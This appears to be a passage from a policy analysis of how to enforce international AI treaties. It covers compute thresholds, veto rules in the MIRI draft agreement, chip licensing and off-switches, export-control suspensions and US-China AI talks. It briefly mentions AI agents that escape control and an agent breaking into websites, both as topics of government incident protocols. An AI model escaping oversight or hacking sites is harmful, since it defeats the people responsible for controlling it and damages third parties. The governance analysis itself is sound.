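India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on the 13th. They ended most aid and arms sales, barred American banks from lending to the Indian government, and required the United States to oppose most World Bank loans to India. Pakistan saw this and still tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May. It considered matching India more important than avoiding the penalty, even though Clinton had offered it aid not to test.

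The United States began undoing the penalty within weeks. Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat, and the sanctions stopped the government credits that paid for it. In July, days before a Pakistani wheat tender, Congress exempted food exports, with the Senate voting unanimously in favor. In October Congress let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton soon did so. A 1999 law made the waiver power permanent. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush waived the remaining 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan because he wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban.

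The automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan took effect as Congress had intended, and neither country could have vetoed them. They faded because the United States found them expensive and then inconvenient. The same could happen with Russia. Under the American plan of 2025, the United States would receive half the profits from investing $100 billion of Russian assets in Ukraine, and American companies would join Russian ones in energy and mining projects. Those companies would lose money if sanctions returned, so they would have the same reason to lobby Congress as the wheat growers had in 1998.

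A Council resolution would make such a reversal harder. To lift UN sanctions on Russia, the United States would need at least eight other votes, and Britain or France could veto its proposal. Russia therefore has good reason to prefer a snapback of national sanctions to a UN one. It cannot veto national sanctions, but the United States could later waive them.

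## Draft AI treaties with compute thresholds

Several research groups have drafted treaties that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, but no government has adopted one. The United States and China are the states best able to break such a limit. They have most of the leading AI companies, and both hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. They would be the main targets of any penalty, yet in the most detailed draft each could apparently block a finding against itself.

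### Limits and approvals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out that draft, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task) until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades. They say they are not well versed in international law and describe their numbers as best guesses.

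The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times that much. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. To make the limits checkable, the draft gives each state 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

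A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in any member state may start only after inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing. If either inspector does nothing, the run cannot begin. The commentary still describes this band as "reporting but not approval", which is probably left over from an earlier version.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares much of its wording with the earlier draft but has the opposite default. This related draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It sets up an international agency to review training runs. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend the period any number of times.

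Under the MIRI rule, the United States and China could each penalize the other without a vote. If the United States suspected China of cheating, American inspectors could withhold approval from every Chinese training run in the middle band, and China could do the same to American runs. But this would stop only training that a state submits for approval, so it would do little against a government already training a banned model in secret.

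### A finding needs the accused's agreement

An Executive Council would govern the MIRI agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. Any member state could complain about another, and the accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that did not resolve the complaint, the complainant could take it to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

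All "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council require consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of a breach. A finding against China, or a call for sanctions on it, therefore appears to need China's agreement, and the same applies to the United States. A lawyer could argue that a finding is not "proactive" because it responds to a complaint, but the draft gives no other rule for making findings. Governments that lost disputes under GATT could also block the rulings against them.

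The veto also affects evidence collection. Inspectors would have continuing access to the declared sites, but a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site would need the Executive Council's consensus. The accused state would also have to approve the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a much stronger rule. Under Article IX, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the convention, which is evidence that great powers will sometimes accept a default-on procedure that applies to them. However, an inspection is not a penalty, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

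Emergency changes also need consensus to stay in force. The Director-General can immediately lower a compute threshold if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another such invention, the Director-General might lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A government that wanted to use the invention could withhold approval and wait for the old threshold to return. A default-on version would keep the lower threshold until both governments agreed to raise it.

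The consensus rule protects the original ban because neither government can relax it alone. Each has what Caron called a reverse veto over ending it. Scher and colleagues count this resistance to short-term pressure as a strength. They also argue that the voting rules should reflect where power lies, that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster, and that the two governments should give up as little autonomy as possible. These are good reasons to expect Washington and Beijing to find the draft easier to sign. But the consensus rule also makes it hard to punish either government for a breach.

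Other countries get no such protection. At first they have no seat on the Executive Council, and the United States and China can together find against them, call for sanctions on them and amend the agreement without their consent.

### Action by individual states

If the Executive Council is deadlocked, enforcement depends on Article XII, which allows any member state to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. They should be a last resort, and except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

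Article XII requires no vote before a state acts. Under the draft's definitions, an unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state needs evidence of the run's size but not of its purpose. The other members promise not to treat a measured response as aggression. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own action had gone too far.

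Scher and colleagues made this power explicit because they think deterrence is central to the agreement. They argue that stating it openly makes the consequences of a breach clearer and allows limits on the response, such as a ban on annexing territory. They also think no treaty could stop a state from defending itself against such a threat. Concentrating chips at declared sites would make them easier to monitor and, in a crisis, to attack.

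Article XII avoids the veto, but it faces Acheson's objection to the Baruch Plan, that punishing a great power would mean war. The United States and China might each doubt that the other would bomb its data centres and risk a nuclear exchange. Economic sanctions and withheld approvals are likelier responses. Either country could impose these alone, but would have to judge whether they were worth the harm to its own economy.

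### Withdrawal

A member can leave the MIRI agreement after 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other states may still act against it under Article XII. The sister draft has the same terms.

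On paper, leaving would hurt a state more than most penalties for a breach. But a government that leaves in order to train a banned model has a strong reason to keep its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. They mention two stronger measures that they left out of the draft: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that need continued permission from several states to work.

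### Majorities, pauses and certificates

The sister draft removes the veto. Its Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need a majority, so eight votes are enough when everyone attends, and no single state can block a finding or vote down an inspection. But the accused state must approve the inspectors, so it could obstruct an inspection by rejecting them. Like the Baruch Plan, the sister draft requires a vote to impose a penalty and requires great powers to accept that others could outvote them. The MIRI commentary warns that such states will join only if joining serves their security and economic interests, and a majority council would probably make that harder.

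*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would be a default-off penalty, because an institute would have to order it.

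Much would depend on which institute had that power. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that, for security reasons, institutes may be able to test in depth only models made by developers in their own country. An American institute would then judge American models while answering to the American government. It might be as reluctant to pause a leading company as the European Commission was to fine France. It would also rely on tests that cannot yet certify that a model is safe, as Britain's own institute has said.

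An earlier draft treaty, written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, would have set a global compute cap. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the cap was 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the MIRI ban, and member states would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The reviews matter because a fixed threshold weakens over time. MIRI uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the threshold stayed the same for three years, developers could do with 10^21 FLOP what had once taken 27 times as much. A government that wanted looser rules would only have to block agreement on a lower threshold.

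Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different approach, jurisdictional certification, in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international organisation would certify that a state complied with agreed AI standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Each government would apply the restrictions at its own border, so no council would need to vote for sanctions.

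Certification solves one problem with the League's sanctions on Italy, which members could ignore without penalty. A state that traded freely with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. But somebody would still have to withdraw the certificate of a state that had started to cheat. Drafters could remove the need for that decision by making certificates expire each year unless the organisation renewed them. A state under suspicion would then lose its certificate by default.

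The penalty would still be harder to enforce against a large country. A small country that lost its certificate would lose access to a large market. But if the United States lost its certificate, the other states would have to give up American AI products or lose their own certificates. Many might prefer to leave the scheme, especially if their companies and public services already depended on those products.

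| Proposal | What starts a penalty | Could the United States or China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Consensus of the Executive Council | Apparently yes |
| MIRI agreement, Article XII | Action by any one member state | No |
| Sister draft | Majority of a 15-member council | No |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A pause by a safety institute | Perhaps, if its own institute decides |
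| Jurisdictional certification | Loss of a certificate | Not by a vote on sanctions |

### How quickly a breach is over

A penalty that takes effect after 30 days may come too late to stop a banned training run. One H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, or 990 × 10^12 FLOP. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, so assume that they manage 40 per cent. Then 10,000 of them perform

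10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 252,500 seconds, or just under three days. The MIRI draft gives 1.2 days because it assumes full speed.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 292 days | 29 days |

With a thirty-day delay like that of the Iran snapback, the smaller cluster could therefore finish a run ten times over the limit before the penalty began. Even under the MIRI timetable, the cluster would have performed 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, already over the limit, by the end of the five days that the accused has to explain itself. A state that gave 12 months' notice of withdrawal but kept training could reach about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP before it left.

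A late penalty might still deter a government that expected it to be severe, but it could not undo the breach, because the state would have the finished model and could copy it. Iran's uranium stockpile also survived the snapback, but Iran needed further work to turn it into a weapon, whereas a trained model might be useful at once. The delay would matter less for very large runs on modest clusters. A 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s would be only about a tenth complete after 30 days, so a penalty then could still stop it before it finished.

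But to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP, the first response would have to shut down the chips within three days on the smaller cluster and seven hours on the larger one. That leaves little time to find out whether the accusation is true.

### Doubtful evidence

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that international proposals depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Without them, inspectors would often have to rely on indirect evidence such as electricity use, network traffic and the operator's own records. A cluster that is answering users' questions can be hard to tell apart from one that is training a new model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical methods for checking and enforcing an agreement, but leaves out the institutions that would settle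 disputes and punish violations, as well as the legal and sovereignty problems.

Even a good detection method could produce mostly false alarms if breaches were rare. In a hypothetical example, inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, and one breaks the limit in a given month. Their method detects a real breach 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. On average, it would produce 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones (999 × 0.01) that month. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real, so automatic sanctions after every alarm would mostly punish innocent states.

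A second check would help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both checks would flag about 0.81 real breaches and 0.1 innocent sites, so nearly nine in ten of the cases flagged twice would be real. The difficulty is what happens to the chips between the two checks.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests a partial penalty for that period. Under Article VII of the sister draft, if the agency cannot be sure that a cluster is complying, the operator must switch it off and inspectors must confirm that it stays off. The agency does not have to prove a breach. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the operator, which is best placed to reduce it by opening its records.

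A short shutdown would be fairly cheap. At the MIRI draft's price for H100s, 10,000 of them cost about $310 million. If they last four years, a week of disuse wastes about $1.5 million of their value. The full cost would be higher, because customers would lose service and the owner would lose income, but it would still be small compared with that of national trade sanctions. The EU's experience with budget fines suggests that officials are more willing to use a modest penalty than a huge one.

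### A default-on version

Suppose that the following clause replaced the Executive Council's power to punish a breach of the training limit:

*If inspectors report a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or a state denies them access to a site for 24 hours, the state switches off the chips concerned at once. Seven days after the report, all other members stop supplying it with AI chips and computing services, unless the Director-General has cleared the site or the Executive Council decides by consensus to stop the penalty.*

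The penalty takes effect when inspectors report that a state has crossed a numerical threshold or refused access, so nobody has to judge the state's intentions. A vote to stop the penalty needs both the United States and China, so either can let a penalty against the other go ahead.

The clause would fail without two other changes. Under the MIRI draft, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the inspectors' reports would have to be exempt from that veto. Challenge inspections would have to go ahead by default, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or a state could block the search that might lead to a report. The Director-General would be fairly safe from pressure, since dismissal needs both governments' agreement. But a new appointment needs it too, and if the post could stay empty, either government could disable the clause by blocking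 an appointment, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals.

Suppose a small country friendly to China trains a banned model on 10,000 imported H100s. Under the original draft, China could block a finding to protect it. Under the new clause, China would need American consent to stop the penalty. If the country defied the order to switch off its chips, it would pass 10^24 FLOP on the third day. It would lose its supply of chips after a week, when a run aimed at 10^25 FLOP would still need three more weeks. Since it could not replace its chips on its own, it would have a strong reason to stop.

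If inspectors reported a prohibited American training run, the United States could not veto the report or stop the penalty alone, but it could refuse to switch off the chips. Other members would then have to cut off its supplies. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which is not very likely to cut off the United States because it relies on American military support. Chips already in American data centres would keep working even if it did. China would probably apply the penalty, but it supplies few of the advanced chips that American companies use. China's most effective reply would be to abandon its own training limits, as each side could do under the SALT agreements, but that would add a second dangerous training programme.

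Losing foreign chips would hurt China only if it still had access to them when the penalty began. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy in November 2026 was the H200, Nvidia's second tier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese orders for it were few because the country was trying to build its own supply. On 16 November the United States also tightened limits on renting chips abroad. Since Washington already withholds so much, threatening to withhold chips adds little. The Iran snapback was a serious threat because the nuclear deal had first lifted the sanctions. Similarly, an AI agreement would have to give China access to chips before losing that access could be a serious threat.

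Suppose inspectors mistake a busy commercial service for a banned run. The operator switches off its chips and opens its records, and the Director-General clears the site within a week. This false alarm causes a short shutdown but stops no trade. The case is harder if the second check is inconclusive. An innocent state may lose its chip supply if the penalty goes ahead, but if an unclear result stops the penalty, a guilty state has a reason to confuse the inspectors. A sensible compromise would be to continue the penalty when the state has withheld access or records, and to replace it with closer monitoring when the state has cooperated fully.

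The default-on clause works best when the target state depends on imported chips. Against the United States or China, it removes the veto over the finding but does not make other states willing or able to impose a serious penalty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). President Trump and President Xi then agreed at the White House to start a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

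The two governments have described the subjects of these talks in broad terms. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned possible protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. China's spokesman said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI. Bessent added in a 10 November speech that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

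Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. This extends a 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither government has announced a training limit, international inspectors or a penalty for breaking these promises.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements do not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. He gives the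 example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country.

MIRI expected early steps of this kind. Its plan for reaching a full agreement begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and leaves binding limits for later. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, because China is near enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

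## AI chips: export controls and licences that lapse by default

Most of the draft AI treaties rely on somebody acting after a breach, for example by calling for sanctions or cutting off the supply of chips. Governments could instead grant access to computing power that expires unless they renew it. Since November 2025 the United States and China have used this default for some of their export controls, though in a dispute about trade rather than AI safety. Researchers have also designed chips that stop working when their licence runs out.

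### The suspensions of November 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an "Entity List" of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Some listed companies got around this by trading through unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign firm if listed parties together own at least half of it. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the rule covers a firm if two listed companies own 30 and 20 per cent of it.

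On 9 October China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The controls covered more of these metals, the equipment and know-how for processing them, and some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. China reportedly produces over 90 per cent of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*.

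Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to pause both sets of controls. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 "absent a future extension", according to the notice quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* says its requirements would "snap back into place". China suspended its October measures for a year. It also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

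The two governments published no joint text, and their accounts differed. The White House said that China would issue general licences that would in effect remove its controls on rare earths and several other materials. China's commerce ministry did not mention such licences, so it was unclear whether some controls from April 2025 still applied. Without an agreed text, the two sides could easily disagree about what would count as a breach.

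### What each government could do alone

Neither government needed the other's consent to extend its suspension, let it lapse or end it early. BIS can reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) attributes this to a 2018 law that exempts such rules from public consultation and the usual wait before they take effect. China's ministry also imposed and paused its controls by announcement.

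The target therefore had no veto in either case. But the government that would impose the penalty was also the only one that could stop it. Under the Iran snapback, France could bring sanctions back even if most of the Security Council wanted to continue the relief, whereas nobody could make Washington let the Affiliates Rule return if Washington found that inconvenient. Other sanctions in national law have the same weakness. Each side could only threaten to restore its own controls if the other did.

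### What happened when the suspensions fell due

On 23 September 2026, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule was still due to return in November unless BIS issued a new rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS had published nothing by 28 October. BIS published the extension on 9 November, the last day of the suspension.

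China announced its own two-month extension the same day, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November, three days before the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to return, China extended the suspension of that ban into January as well, as Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) reports. All of the controls remain suspended rather than repealed, so if BIS does nothing, the Affiliates Rule takes effect when the new suspension ends.

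Because of the default, both governments had to decide by a deadline, but this did not test whether either would accept the consequences of letting the controls return. BIS gave no substantive reason for its extension. The likely reason is the bargain in which the United States paused its rule in exchange for Chinese rare earths. Morrison Foerster observes that many people saw altering the timing of an export rule in trade talks as a change from Washington's past practice. The threat of losing rare earths evidently had some influence on the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, although its concession was small and temporary.

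### Expiry by date and penalty for breach

When Bessent announced the extension, he said that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of American soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Restoring a major export control over that shortfall would have been disproportionate. But the episode shows how an expiry date differs from a penalty for breach, since the date arrives whether or not anyone has cheated. A state can lose its access on that date despite keeping every promise, or cheat the day after a renewal and keep its access until the next expiry date.

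An expiry date deters a breach only if the breach makes renewal less likely:

deterrent = (chance of renewal after compliance − chance of renewal after a breach) × cost of losing access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 40 to a state. If the chance of renewal is 0.9 when it complies and 0.8 when it cheats, the deterrent is an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4. Deterring a breach worth 10 would require a gap of more than 0.25 between the two chances. A state has no reason to comply if it expects renewal whatever it does, or if it expects the other side to let the suspension lapse anyway.

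An AI agreement could make renewal depend on conduct, as with the expiring certificates suggested earlier. Access to chips might lapse every 60 days unless inspectors certify that they have seen the declared sites and found no banned training. Inspectors would still have to be willing to withhold a certificate, but that is a smaller step than declaring a breach.

### How a licensed chip works

Export controls affect the chips that a state has yet to buy. To affect the chips it already has, a government would need some control over whether they run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple way to do this with firmware, the basic software built into a chip. A licence is a small file that names one chip and says how many clock cycles it may run, a clock cycle being one tick of the chip's internal clock. A regulator signs the file with a secret digital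 key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. The process has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a correctly signed licence that it has not used before.
2. If it finds one, it records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The chip runs normally while the meter counts down.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

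Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a chip would use that up in about 7.7 days.

A later design builds the same idea into the chip's circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling an essential operation. A block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use the licence twice. The licence raises the allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

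Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to reach a chip that is in an unknown place and disconnected from the internet. A chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed avoids this problem, because nobody has to send it an order to switch off. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the licences can be delivered on a storage device, so the scheme also works at sites with no outside connection. They call the refusal to renew a "pause button".

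Some licensing schemes would slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Slowing the chip harms an innocent owner less, but is too weak against a large cluster. At 1 per cent, 100,000 H100s do as much work as 1,000 at full performance and could still complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 29 days.

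### Who holds the keys

Petrie leaves open who would sign the licences, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. To guard against the theft of a key, he suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. The choice of signers and threshold also determines who can impose the penalty. If *n* governments hold keys and *k* must sign, the chips stop when *n* − *k* + 1 refuse.

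| Key-holders | Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 1 | 1 | Every other state depends on Washington |
| United States and China | 2 of 2 | 1 | Either can stop the other's chips |
| Nine governments, two-thirds rule | 6 of 9 | 4 | An accused state needs only five others to sign |
| Nine governments, simple majority | 5 of 9 | 5 | An accused state needs only four others to sign |

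When chip licences need signatures from both the United States and China, either government can penalise the other by refusing to sign. Suppose that inspectors report a banned training run at a Chinese site. American officials stop signing licences for the chips there, and the chips halt when their allowance runs out. China cannot keep them running with its signature alone. The penalty does not require a council to find a breach or a third country to enforce sanctions. The need for consensus protects an accused government under the MIRI draft treaty, but it works against the accused under shared keys, because both governments must agree to keep the chips running.

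China could answer by refusing to sign for American chips, even at sites where nobody suspects a breach, so a guilty state could punish its accuser. Since each licence names a single chip, both sides could confine a dispute to one data centre, but either could widen it until every licensed chip in both countries had stopped. A general shutdown is a safe outcome if the only aim is to prevent dangerous training, but it would be extremely expensive. A government that foresaw one might keep signing despite good evidence of a breach.

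A larger group of key-holders makes a shutdown out of spite less likely, but the outcome again depends on winning votes. Under the two-thirds rule, an accused state can sign for itself and needs five of the other eight governments to sign to keep its chips running. This is easier than winning the Security Council vote that Russia and China lost over Iran.

The agreement would also have to specify what happens when a key-holder does not reply. Counting silence as consent would make the penalty default-off, while counting it as refusal would let a broken connection shut down a compliant data centre. Petrie proposes making licences last for days, so that the parties have time to restore contact.

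### What a refusal leaves running

A long licence protects innocent users from accidents, but it also lets a guilty state go on computing after the other side has stopped signing. Suppose that a state has 100,000 H100s on 30-day licences, with renewal dates spread evenly over the month. If renewals stop today, some chips halt within hours and others run for another 30 days, so they run for 15 days on average. At the 40 per cent use assumed earlier for the treaty thresholds, they can still perform

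100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about fifty times a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Shorter licences help more than staggered expiry dates, but staggering at least makes the amount of computation left under unexpired licences predictable. If every licence expired on the same day, that amount could be anywhere from zero to about 10^26 FLOP, and a state that planned to cheat would begin just after a renewal.

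| Length of staggered licences | Computation left after renewals stop |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 12 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Only the 12-hour licences keep the remainder below the limit, but they leave little time to repair a broken connection. Petrie assumes two licences a day in one of his calculations for the hardware design, so he evidently thinks such a short period is workable.

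Licences that count operations instead of days would directly cap how much computation chips can do after a refusal to renew. If no chip ever holds an allowance of more than 10^19 operations, 100,000 chips can perform at most 10^24 after a refusal, however fast they run. Petrie's hardware design counts operations, whereas his firmware design counts clock cycles, which measure how long a chip runs rather than how much it computes.

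The cap would require frequent renewals. At 40 per cent use, an H100 would use up a licence for 10^19 operations in about seven hours, so a busy cluster of this size would need some 340,000 licences a day. A state with a million chips would need a tenth of that allowance per chip, so each chip would need a new licence every 42 minutes. Computers could sign that many licences, but inspectors could not review each one, so in practice each government would sign automatically until somebody told it to stop.

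Licences do little to detect a breach, because a chip uses up its allowance in the same way whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A government that renews licences automatically during a secret training run helps to complete it. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only approved workloads, which would make such a run harder to hide.

### How close the technology is

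Firmware licensing could come first. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a working demonstration would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that existing chips might support the scheme within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the security features that firmware licensing needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues also judged it easy to introduce, but rated its resistance to tampering as low. They cited Intel's On Demand service, which unlocks features of a processor after the customer has bought it, as a commercial precedent.

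The stronger versions are much further from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, classes off-switches built into the circuits and meters that count operations as plausible but without a working prototype. It rates shared control of training runs by several governments as "speculative", its lowest grade. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work had begun in 2026, enough chips would be in use between 2031 and 2034.

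Governments and companies are now focusing on locating chips, which is easier than switching them off. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Engineers have demonstrated this on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia's tool for checking the identity and location of chips covers more than 100,000 processors.

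Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, and it would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors it, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That bill would require an advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting, which would give one state control over the licences.

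### States that make, stockpile or control chips

A threat to withhold chips or licences has little force against China, because American export limits already leave it with little to lose. Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200 to China, Eastland reports, and the company's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The AI Overwatch Act, also attached to the defence bill, would make it harder for a future president to relax these limits, and so harder to offer China chips that the United States could later threaten to withhold.

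A state that makes its own chips can leave out the licence mechanism. How soon China could make enough good chips is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key manufacturing tools, and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. Either way, secure licensing may take about as long to develop as a few companies will continue to dominate chipmaking, so governments that wait may finish the technology after they have lost the power to require it.

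Stockpiles are a more immediate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them to China. If China's chips matched the H100, 1% of them could together perform 10^24 FLOP in under three days. Older chips often lack the security features that licensing needs. A firmware update would work for some, but the owner has to install it, and a government that plans to cheat will not. Hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

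Over time, a stockpile matters less in the competition between states. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, a stockpile that stays the same size falls to an eighth of its original share in two and a half years. But a fixed training limit does not grow with the world's supply of chips, so a state could still break it with an old stockpile that is useless for keeping up with the leaders. A licensing scheme would therefore have to begin with states declaring their existing chips and inspectors looking for undeclared ones.

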